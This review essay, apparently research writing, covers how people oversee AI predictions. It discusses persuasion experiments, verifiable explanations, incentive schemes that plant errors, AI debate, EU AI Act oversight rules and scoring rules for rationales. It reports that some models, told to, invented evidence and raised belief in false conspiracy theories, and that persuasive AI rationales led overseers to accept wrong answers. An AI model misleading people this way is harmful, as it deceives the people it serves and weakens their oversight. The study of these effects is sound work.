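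In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasion affects accuracy. People earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

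| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. If we count agreeing with the persuader as accepting its prediction, they would have accepted 70.2% of right answers and 29.8% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.06 and a threshold (c) of 0. When Claude argued for an answer, people accepted 82.4% of right answers and 44.9% of wrong ones. Their d′ was still 1.06, but c fell to −0.40. On these averages, Claude's arguments made people more willing to agree but did not change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. By the break-even formula, a persuader like this would improve people's answers if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

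No group saw Claude's answer without its arguments, so some of this effect may come from the answer alone. People's agreement with Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 points per question as the quiz went on, with no clear decline for its right ones.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth has an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model told to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The figures below are average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

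| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two rows show no average advantage for truth, although in the first study very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. A plain instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by more than half and left the honest arguments about as effective as before. The instruction worked partly because the model refused to promote the theory in 15% of conversations, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory.

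The fourth study used newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that don't follow instructions to mislead people, but an operator can still choose a model that does.

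A model told to be accurate can also create a false impression with true statements. Costello and colleagues checked the models' claims and separately analyzed the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In these conversations, belief in a conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points when standard GPT-4o argued for it, almost exactly the model's overall average.

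## What helps an overseer reject wrong predictions?

To catch a wrong prediction, an overseer needs a way to check the prediction itself, not just the facts in its rationale, and a reason to make the effort.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to be sure. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that take very long to find but little time to check. Even in the maze, a route that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's route is wrong, since there may be another way through.

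By this argument, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The drawn route helps even if the AI found the exit another way. A faithful account of how much each fact counted towards a prediction helps less, because people still can't tell whether the AI weighed the facts correctly.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments to see whether people given an AI and its explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation let them check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people achieved the same result with only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The difference is large, but five tasks are few, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were public.

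In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the argument with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its route highlighted. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced how often they did.

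The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue from the point where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, and skip checking an explanation when it takes as much work as solving the problem.

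Wrong answers in these mazes were unusually easy for the overseer to detect, because the researchers made sure that each one came with a route through a wall. Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that a language model's argument for a wrong answer often has no such visible flaw.

A forecast is even harder to check, because nobody can verify today that a student will drop out in two years. The university adviser can verify that the student's fees are unpaid, and could look up how many earlier students with similar records dropped out. The second check is much more informative, but the adviser can't do it with the rationale alone.

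### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same kind of explanation can be nearly useless on one task and very useful on another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students in science and engineering, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, which was 3.66 out of five when they answered alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

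The other two studies compared separate groups of 20 students. One used harder puzzles of the same kind, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each study. The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

| Task and form of help | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Correct overall |
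|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's answer and its explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer and its explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

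(The first figure in the last column is calculated from the other two in its row.)

On the puzzles, students who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80 errors, while students who read a language model's explanation corrected 13 of 80. However, the test across all the groups with AI help just missed the usual standard of significance (p = .055), and their overall accuracy didn't differ reliably either. The answers with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and those with probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

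Students with probabilities also rejected more of the right answers, 24% compared with 16% for students with explanations. If the difference in rejecting wrong answers is real, the probabilities lead to more correct decisions at these rates only when the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. Even with the AI right just 60% of the time, the students with probabilities barely beat accepting every answer, which would have scored 60%.

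On the logic questions, the model's explanations helped students both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. Students who read them were right 72.5% of the time, well ahead of every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They still corrected fewer than half of its errors, 38 of 80, compared with 22 for students who saw only the answer. The paper prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for errors corrected, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Further tests support the accuracy result, but the result for corrections rests more on the raw counts.

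Fok and Weld's argument could explain the contrast. Readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question itself, but they have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the two studies also differed in the models they used and the quality of the explanations. ChatGPT-5, the model used for the logic questions, often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so those probabilities were a poor warning of errors. The result is promising but needs repeating, because each group had only 20 students.

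The paper's claims have changed. An early abstract, listed under Cohen, Feng and Bloch, described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. It reported that explanations of the puzzles made people substantially less able to recover from AI errors, and that probabilities did significantly better. The current version drops the phrase and both claims, and reports no significant difference between the forms of help on the puzzles. Citing the paper as proof that explanations stop people from catching errors therefore relies on a claim that was dropped. Both versions report that explanations worked best on logic questions.

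### Evidence beside the verdict, or instead of it

Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although most participants never clicked on one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They could open two source documents in the same window, and all but three participants opened at least one.

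| What came with the verdict and the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Argument for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The differences between the groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't increase over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. That may be right, but people still used wrong verdicts four points more often when they saw arguments for the verdict, about the same increase as one-sided explanations produced in the earlier experiments. This study is too small to distinguish such an effect from zero.

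The sensitivity of about 1 in every group is more impressive, since participants in the comparable experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues never got above 0.6. Easy access to evidence could plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group had the evidence and the claims may just have been easier to judge.

Explanations made people check less. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. This did no measurable harm here, but it would matter if an explanation misreported a document that the reader didn't open.

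Another option is to hide the AI's verdict and show people only what it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

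The researchers gave people only the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, on which it was right 60.5% of the time. They tried nine forms of help, each with its own group of raters. Only showing raters the search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. If agreeing with the hidden verdict counts as accepting it, raters' sensitivity, which measures how well they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, rose from about 0.85 to 1.18.

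Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Withholding the reasoning and verdicts therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points on the cases the AI had judged correctly. Raters with the evidence were also slow, at about 15 sentences an hour, although Jain and colleagues don't report how fast unaided raters were on the same sentences.

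By a later round of experiments, the raters had improved so much that unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of all sentences. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences (p = .647), and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. This fits the pattern among doctors and laypeople, where advice that helps a novice can hurt someone with better judgment. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its form of help still works as its overseers gain experience.

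### Deciding first, and writing down why

Another common proposal is to change the procedure so that overseers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing" measures in 2021, including making people wait for the AI's advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures reduced acceptance of right predictions as well as wrong ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which would make the measures hard to keep in place.

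Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction seems to protect people mainly when they are confident in their own answer. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, where everyone answered before seeing the AI's choice, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. Sticking with a confident answer helps only if confident people tend to be right. The novices in Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment also decided first, but they still accepted most of the wrong predictions that contradicted their judgments. Deciding first also removes the time savings the system was supposed to provide, because an adviser still has to judge every student.

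A more radical procedure is to give no recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some got the AI's recommendation with or without further material, and some could only explore the evidence and the uncertainty around it. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. Recommendations with explanations lowered it most, by 0.34 on the c scale, compared with 0.19 for a bare recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much of it as people without AI.

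The lower threshold that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" isn't obviously a fault, because participants were very reluctant to report a theme at first (c of about 1.16) and the shift moved them towards the middle. Exploring without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, two thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups. Exploring might still be worthwhile where one kind of error is much worse than the other and the original threshold was right.

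Asking people to write down their reasons has worked much better. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each. The researchers had designed four suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. For example, one flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another drew an invalid conclusion from possible results. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and half also had to justify every decision in writing.

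Students who only made a choice accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also wrote reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones. Sensitivity to the difference rose from about 0.49 to 1.31, one of the largest improvements in any of these experiments. The improvement appeared for all four kinds of flaw.

Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time to review all eight was about five minutes with written justifications and two minutes without. Having to write a justification didn't guarantee that students thought about the suggestions. About 16% of those who had to write one still accepted all eight, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common justifications for accepting a flawed suggestion were vague approvals such as "it's reasonable", and some students repeated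 the benefits the AI had claimed.

This result is a little surprising, since people who explain why something might be true usually become more confident that it is. One difference is that Tao and colleagues let students argue for either decision and made both equally laborious. If an organisation required reasons only for accepting a prediction, rejecting it would be easier, and overseers could reject correct predictions as a result. The students were also judging changes to their own work, half of the suggestions were bad, and many of the flaws were visible to someone who knew the proposal. An adviser who writes a sentence about a stranger's risk of dropping out has less knowledge to draw on. The reasons an overseer writes may also just be the AI's, as the causal inference practitioners showed.

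### Paying people to check

People who know how to find errors may still not bother to look for them. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when they were paid 50 cents.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) paid some participants extra for solving images themselves. The 180 participants had five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted images. They saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or solve the image themselves. The standard group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 more if they solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Both bonuses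 required a correct answer but did not depend on whether the AI was wrong, so nobody earned money specifically for catching an error.

| Payment | AI's answer accepted outright | Correct | Images finished | Correct answers in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Bonus on low-confidence images | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 15.4 |

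The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it. Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but neither improved accuracy much. The researchers report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant. But by their own measure the gain is 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally be indistinguishable from chance, so their weighting of the data seems to have made the estimate look more precise than it was. The targeted bonus also slowed people down enough that they gave fewer correct answers in total.

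Some participants gamed the scheme by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. Such matching answers made up 45% with a bonus on every image and 17% with no bonus, though some matches in both cases must have been honest agreement. Participants also turned down more good advice on images where the AI was better than humans, with outright acceptance falling from 73% to 52% under the targeted bonus and to 30% under the bonus on every image.

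Paying overseers to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, overseers of a reliable AI spend their effort checking output that is almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. An employer may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

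Suppose checking a prediction always reveals whether it is wrong but takes effort worth $1 to the overseer. The employer pays a fixed bonus for each correct decision. If the AI is wrong with probability e, checking raises the overseer's expected pay by e times the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $1/e to make checking worthwhile.

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct decision | Pay for 100 decisions | Errors caught | Pay per error caught |
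|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | $500 | 20 | $25 |
| 5% | $20 | $2,000 | 5 | $400 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

In every row, the effort of checking 100 predictions is worth $100, and the rest of the money pays for decisions that would have been right anyway. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that every payment based only on the accuracy of the final decisions has this problem. More elaborate bonuses may grow more slowly than $1/e as errors become rarer, but they still grow without limit.

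Paying only for errors caught would be much cheaper. With a 1% error rate, a reward of $100 per caught error makes checking worthwhile and costs about $1 per prediction. But the employer has to find out which predictions were wrong, and the overseer has to stay alert even though only about one case in a hundred offers a reward.

Yin and colleagues avoid both problems by planting errors. The employer replaces a known share of the AI's predictions with false ones and pays the overseer a bonus for correcting each one. If the employer plants one error in every ten predictions, a $10 bonus is enough in the example above. The employer again pays about $100 in total per hundred predictions, however accurate the AI becomes.

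This scheme needs changes for yes-or-no predictions. Yin and colleagues assume that effort never leads anyone to reject a correct answer, but an overseer who rejected every "will fail" would collect every bonus without checking anything. The employer would have to deduct money for rejecting correct predictions. Frequent planted errors could also make honest overseers too suspicious of a system that is nearly always right. The planted errors must look like real ones, and someone must remove any that the overseer misses before a student loses a tutoring place.

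Sending people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong costs less. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but almost 40% of those where its confidence was lowest. By the formula above, checking only these sentences, 15% of the total, reduces the pay needed per correct decision from about $8 to $2.50. When several raters were given evidence and voted on each of these sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But more than half of the AI's errors, about 125 out of 236, were in the high-confidence sentences, which no one checked.

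*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose the skills oversight requires by spending their time as overseers, and that automation leaves them least prepared for the unusual cases where they are most needed. This is another reason rare errors are difficult, and money doesn't fix it. Planted errors might at least give overseers some practice.

### Letting AIs argue with each other

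In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs could debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. An AI that defends a wrong answer must eventually make a false claim, and its opponent can point to that claim. The judge then has to check one statement instead of a whole argument, so debate is another way to make checking easier.

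Two 2024 papers, one by Akbir Khan and colleagues and the other by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested debate with language models. Khan's judges, some of them human, couldn't read the text the debaters were arguing about, while Kenton's judges were language models weaker than the debaters. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier research, debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

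Newer results with human judges are sparse and not very encouraging. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, including a simple debate in which raters saw two full analyses of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. When the AI's verdict was wrong, these raters did no worse than unaided raters, so the second analysis apparently prevented the over-reliance that a single one caused. But they did no better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, and they were significantly less accurate than raters who saw only the evidence (p = .003). Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored both analyses. Two-sided explanations had similarly limited benefits in experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues.

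None of these was a full debate, because neither side could answer the other. With no reply to point out the false claim, the judge had to find it alone. An exchange with several rounds might work better, but the judge would have to read even more.

Debate also hides the AI's own verdict if it presents both answers as equals. A judge who picks the right side 75% of the time does worse than someone who accepts the verdicts of an AI that is right 88% of the time. Debate therefore makes the most sense when the AI's verdict is little better than a guess, or when people have reason to suspect that the AI is misleading them.

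Forecasts are also an awkward subject for debate between AIs. In a debate over whether a student will drop out, one AI could cite failed courses and unpaid fees, and the other could cite good attendance and a new part-time job that will cover the debt, without either telling a lie that its opponent could expose.

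## Can rationales be required without rewarding rhetoric?

If written rationales mostly make overseers accept more predictions, an organisation could stop showing them, but it would still need reasons for other purposes, and the law sometimes requires them. Whether those reasons are honest depends partly on how much the writer, human or model, is rewarded for making them sound good.

### Why ask for reasons at all

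The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or wrong decisions if they don't know why an algorithm made them. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. A student who didn't get a tutoring place could ask the university to correct a wrong grade only if they knew the grade had counted in the decision.

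Reasons can also help expose bias, settle who is responsible and teach people something. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) mention all three in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* when explaining why oversight and explanations matter. They asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know more about how the AI reached its grades and where it was weak.

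A rationale has to be faithful if people will use it to contest decisions or find bias, because a student who disputes an invented reason hasn't challenged the real one. It has to be correct if people will learn from it. It doesn't have to be persuasive for any of these uses, and the overseer often doesn't have to read it before deciding. A university could let its advisers decide from the record and the prediction, and keep the rationale for appeals and audits. The advisers would then lose whatever help the rationale gives in catching errors, which was considerable for the logic questions but small or uncertain in most other experiments.

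### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The article emphasizes this awareness for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

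Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organisation that used the AI must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

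Articles 14 and 86 now have different starting dates. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The amendment didn't postpone the right in Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still dates from 2 August 2026.

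On paper, people gained a right to explanations 16 months before organisations must make effective oversight possible. But few may be able to use it yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Even those systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. It is therefore unclear how a court would handle a request for an explanation today.

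Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. They also think a duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since people in the investment experiments who distrusted AI still followed its advice.

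Neither article requires a written rationale for every prediction. A provider could add one anyway, along with a warning about automation bias, and claim to have supported oversight, even if the rationale's only effect was to make overseers accept more predictions.

### How a bonus for approval distorts a forecast

Suppose the university pays someone to state the probability, p, that a student will drop out. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the student drops out and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster's true belief is q, the score they should expect is

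q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the best expected score comes from reporting q honestly. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60%, 0.25 if they say 70% and 0.40 if they say 100%. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called *proper*. The squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain difference between p and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

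Now suppose the university also pays for a good rationale. Let A(p) be the approval that the rationale receives when the forecast is p, and let λ be the weight of approval in the payment. Leaving out the term that the forecaster can't change, the expected payment is

−(p − q)² + λA(p).

At its highest point the slope is zero, so −2(p − q) + λA′(p) = 0, which gives

p = q + λA′(p)/2.

Here A′(p) is how fast approval rises with the forecast. If λ is 0.2 and approval rises one for one with p, a forecaster scores best by reporting ten percentage points above what they believe. One who believes 60% would report 70%, losing 0.01 in expected accuracy and gaining 0.02 from approval.

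Approval might instead rise with confidence in either direction, as it did for the students who preferred overconfident financial advisers. The last column below assumes that approval rises one for one with the prediction's distance from 50%.

| True belief | Best report, no bonus | Best report, approval rises with p | Best report, approval rises with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
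| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% or 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When confidence earns approval, nobody reports a probability between 40% and 60%, so the adviser never learns which cases are close to even. An adviser who knew the exact bonus could correct most of these reports, but not those at 100%, which could reflect any belief above 90%. In practice, nobody knows the bonus precisely, and it varies between readers. Training a model on a mixture of accuracy and human approval creates the same trade-off.

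If approval can't depend on p, A′ is zero and the reported p is no longer distorted. But the text can still mislead, because the writer still gets a higher reward for a paragraph that people like. An honest 60% could come with text that makes it feel like 90%.

### What forecasting tournaments paid for

The simplest solution is to ask for rationales but reward only accuracy. Forecasting tournaments have largely worked this way. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) analysed several tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored between 2010 and 2020. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers scored the probabilities with the Brier score or a close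 variant.

The drawback is that forecasters have little reason to put effort into the text. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. A forecaster who spent ten hours on each would need at least 300 hours. Some forecasters reported spending longer preparing a talk than on a typical question in a tournament with big prizes. In the 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, rationales averaged 73 words.

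Organisers can also give separate prizes for accuracy and for rationales, so that judges' approval of a rationale doesn't affect the accuracy score. In a small tournament described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score from May to September, while Chris Adams wrote the best rationale in September. But a forecaster who wants both prizes still has a reason to exaggerate if the judges of the rationales can see the forecasts.

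Even unpaid rationales contained some information about who forecast well. Karvetski and colleagues scored the texts with software and found two features that predicted accuracy better than length did. One was the use of comparison classes, such as how often North Korea had launched such missiles before, rather than speculation about Kim Jong Un's state of mind. The other was "dialectical complexity", or weighing conflicting considerations rather than giving reasons for only one side.

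Among 485 forecasters in the 2019 tournament, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with the use of comparison classes and 0.20 with dialectical complexity. In data from 2010 to 2015, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. By the conversion used earlier for experts and formulas, a correlation of 0.32 means that, of two forecasters, the one who uses more comparison classes will be more accurate about 60% of the time. These correlations are based on each person's averages over at least ten questions, so an overseer who reads one rationale learns even less about whether the prediction is right. Tentative wording such as "maybe" correlated with accuracy in 2019 (0.17) but not in the earlier data (0.03).

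An organisation could turn these findings into a checklist and reward rationales that satisfy it. Psychologists call judging people by how they decide *process accountability*, and judging them by the results *outcome accountability*. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the earlier tournaments, compared the two among roughly 2,000 forecasters. It judged some on accuracy, some on how well their rationales followed guidelines from their training, and some on both. The guidelines included giving comparison classes and considering other perspectives.

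These are the averages for trained forecasters that year, with accuracy in standard deviations above the mean. The first row shows the ordinary tournament groups, which had no rationale grading.

| Judged on | Words, working alone | Accuracy, working alone | Words, in teams | Accuracy, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy and rationale | 58 | 0.09 | 68 | 0.22 |
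| Rationale | 62 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.18 |

Forecasters judged on their rationales (process accountability) wrote 16 to 20 more words than those judged on accuracy, but were no more accurate. Across all four years of data, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that process accountability added 21 words and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations. Training added 16 words and improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and working in a team added 9 words and improved it by 0.18. Process accountability increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training did, so forecasters used this recommended method without gaining much of the accuracy usually associated with it.

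The table gives no significance tests, and each group had only about 80 to 210 forecasters, so the apparent advantage of judging lone forecasters on both could be chance. Process accountability may still be worthwhile for someone who makes too few forecasts for their accuracy to be measured reliably. But a checklist should at least make people write out their reasoning. When forecasters simply ticked a box to say they had considered a comparison class, the ticks had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's scoring of what they wrote.

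### Grading without seeing the forecast

An organisation that wants to pay for rationales can hide the forecasts from the graders, which removes the direct link between approval and p. However, a rationale can still reveal the forecast through a sentence such as "this student is almost certain to leave". If approval still rises with p, but half as fast as before, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% reports 65%.

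The writer could leave out the conclusion and list only the comparison class and the evidence on each side. This would hide more of the forecast from graders, although the choice of facts can still hint at it. Blind graders can still prefer fluent writing, so the organisation should check whether highly graded rationales come with better Brier scores. If they don't, the grades probably measure style. Direct experiments on blind grading of forecasts are hard to find, so any estimate of how much it would help is a guess.

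A more demanding test is whether a rationale makes its readers more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues mention a 2017 study in which Schwartz and colleagues looked for features of comments that made other forecasters more accurate. A university could ask a reader for a probability before and after reading, and pay the writer for the improvement in the reader's Brier score. The writer would then do best if the reader came to share the writer's belief.

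Even this payment can reward exaggeration. Suppose the reader starts at 30% and moves only halfway towards the probability the writer argues for. To bring the reader to 60%, the writer has to argue for 90%. The payment works as intended only if readers take rationales at face value, and encouraging them to do that is dangerous.

### Scoring the claims inside a rationale

A rationale is easier to check if it contains predictions of its own. RAND's two winners both recommended breaking a problem into parts with probabilities. A forecaster might give the student a 70% chance of failing an exam in March, a 75% chance of dropping out after failing it and a 25% chance of dropping out after passing. These imply a 60% chance of dropping out overall (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The university can score the exam prediction in March, long before it knows who graduates. If the forecaster reports 70% overall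 instead, the university can see at once that this is inconsistent with the parts.

Writers who choose their own sub-predictions will choose easy ones. Anyone can get a nearly perfect Brier score by predicting with 99% confidence that a student will still be enrolled next week. Karvetski and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing each forecast with a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, which gives almost no credit for being right about something obvious.

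A sub-prediction can also be hard but irrelevant to the main prediction. In the example, knowing the exam result would improve the expected Brier score for dropping out from 0.24 to about 0.19, but knowing whether the student will join a sports club might not improve it at all. The university could choose the sub-questions itself, using data on past students to find early events that predict dropping out. It still couldn't score every prediction, because when a student fails the exam, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had passed.

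### Predicting the model's other answers

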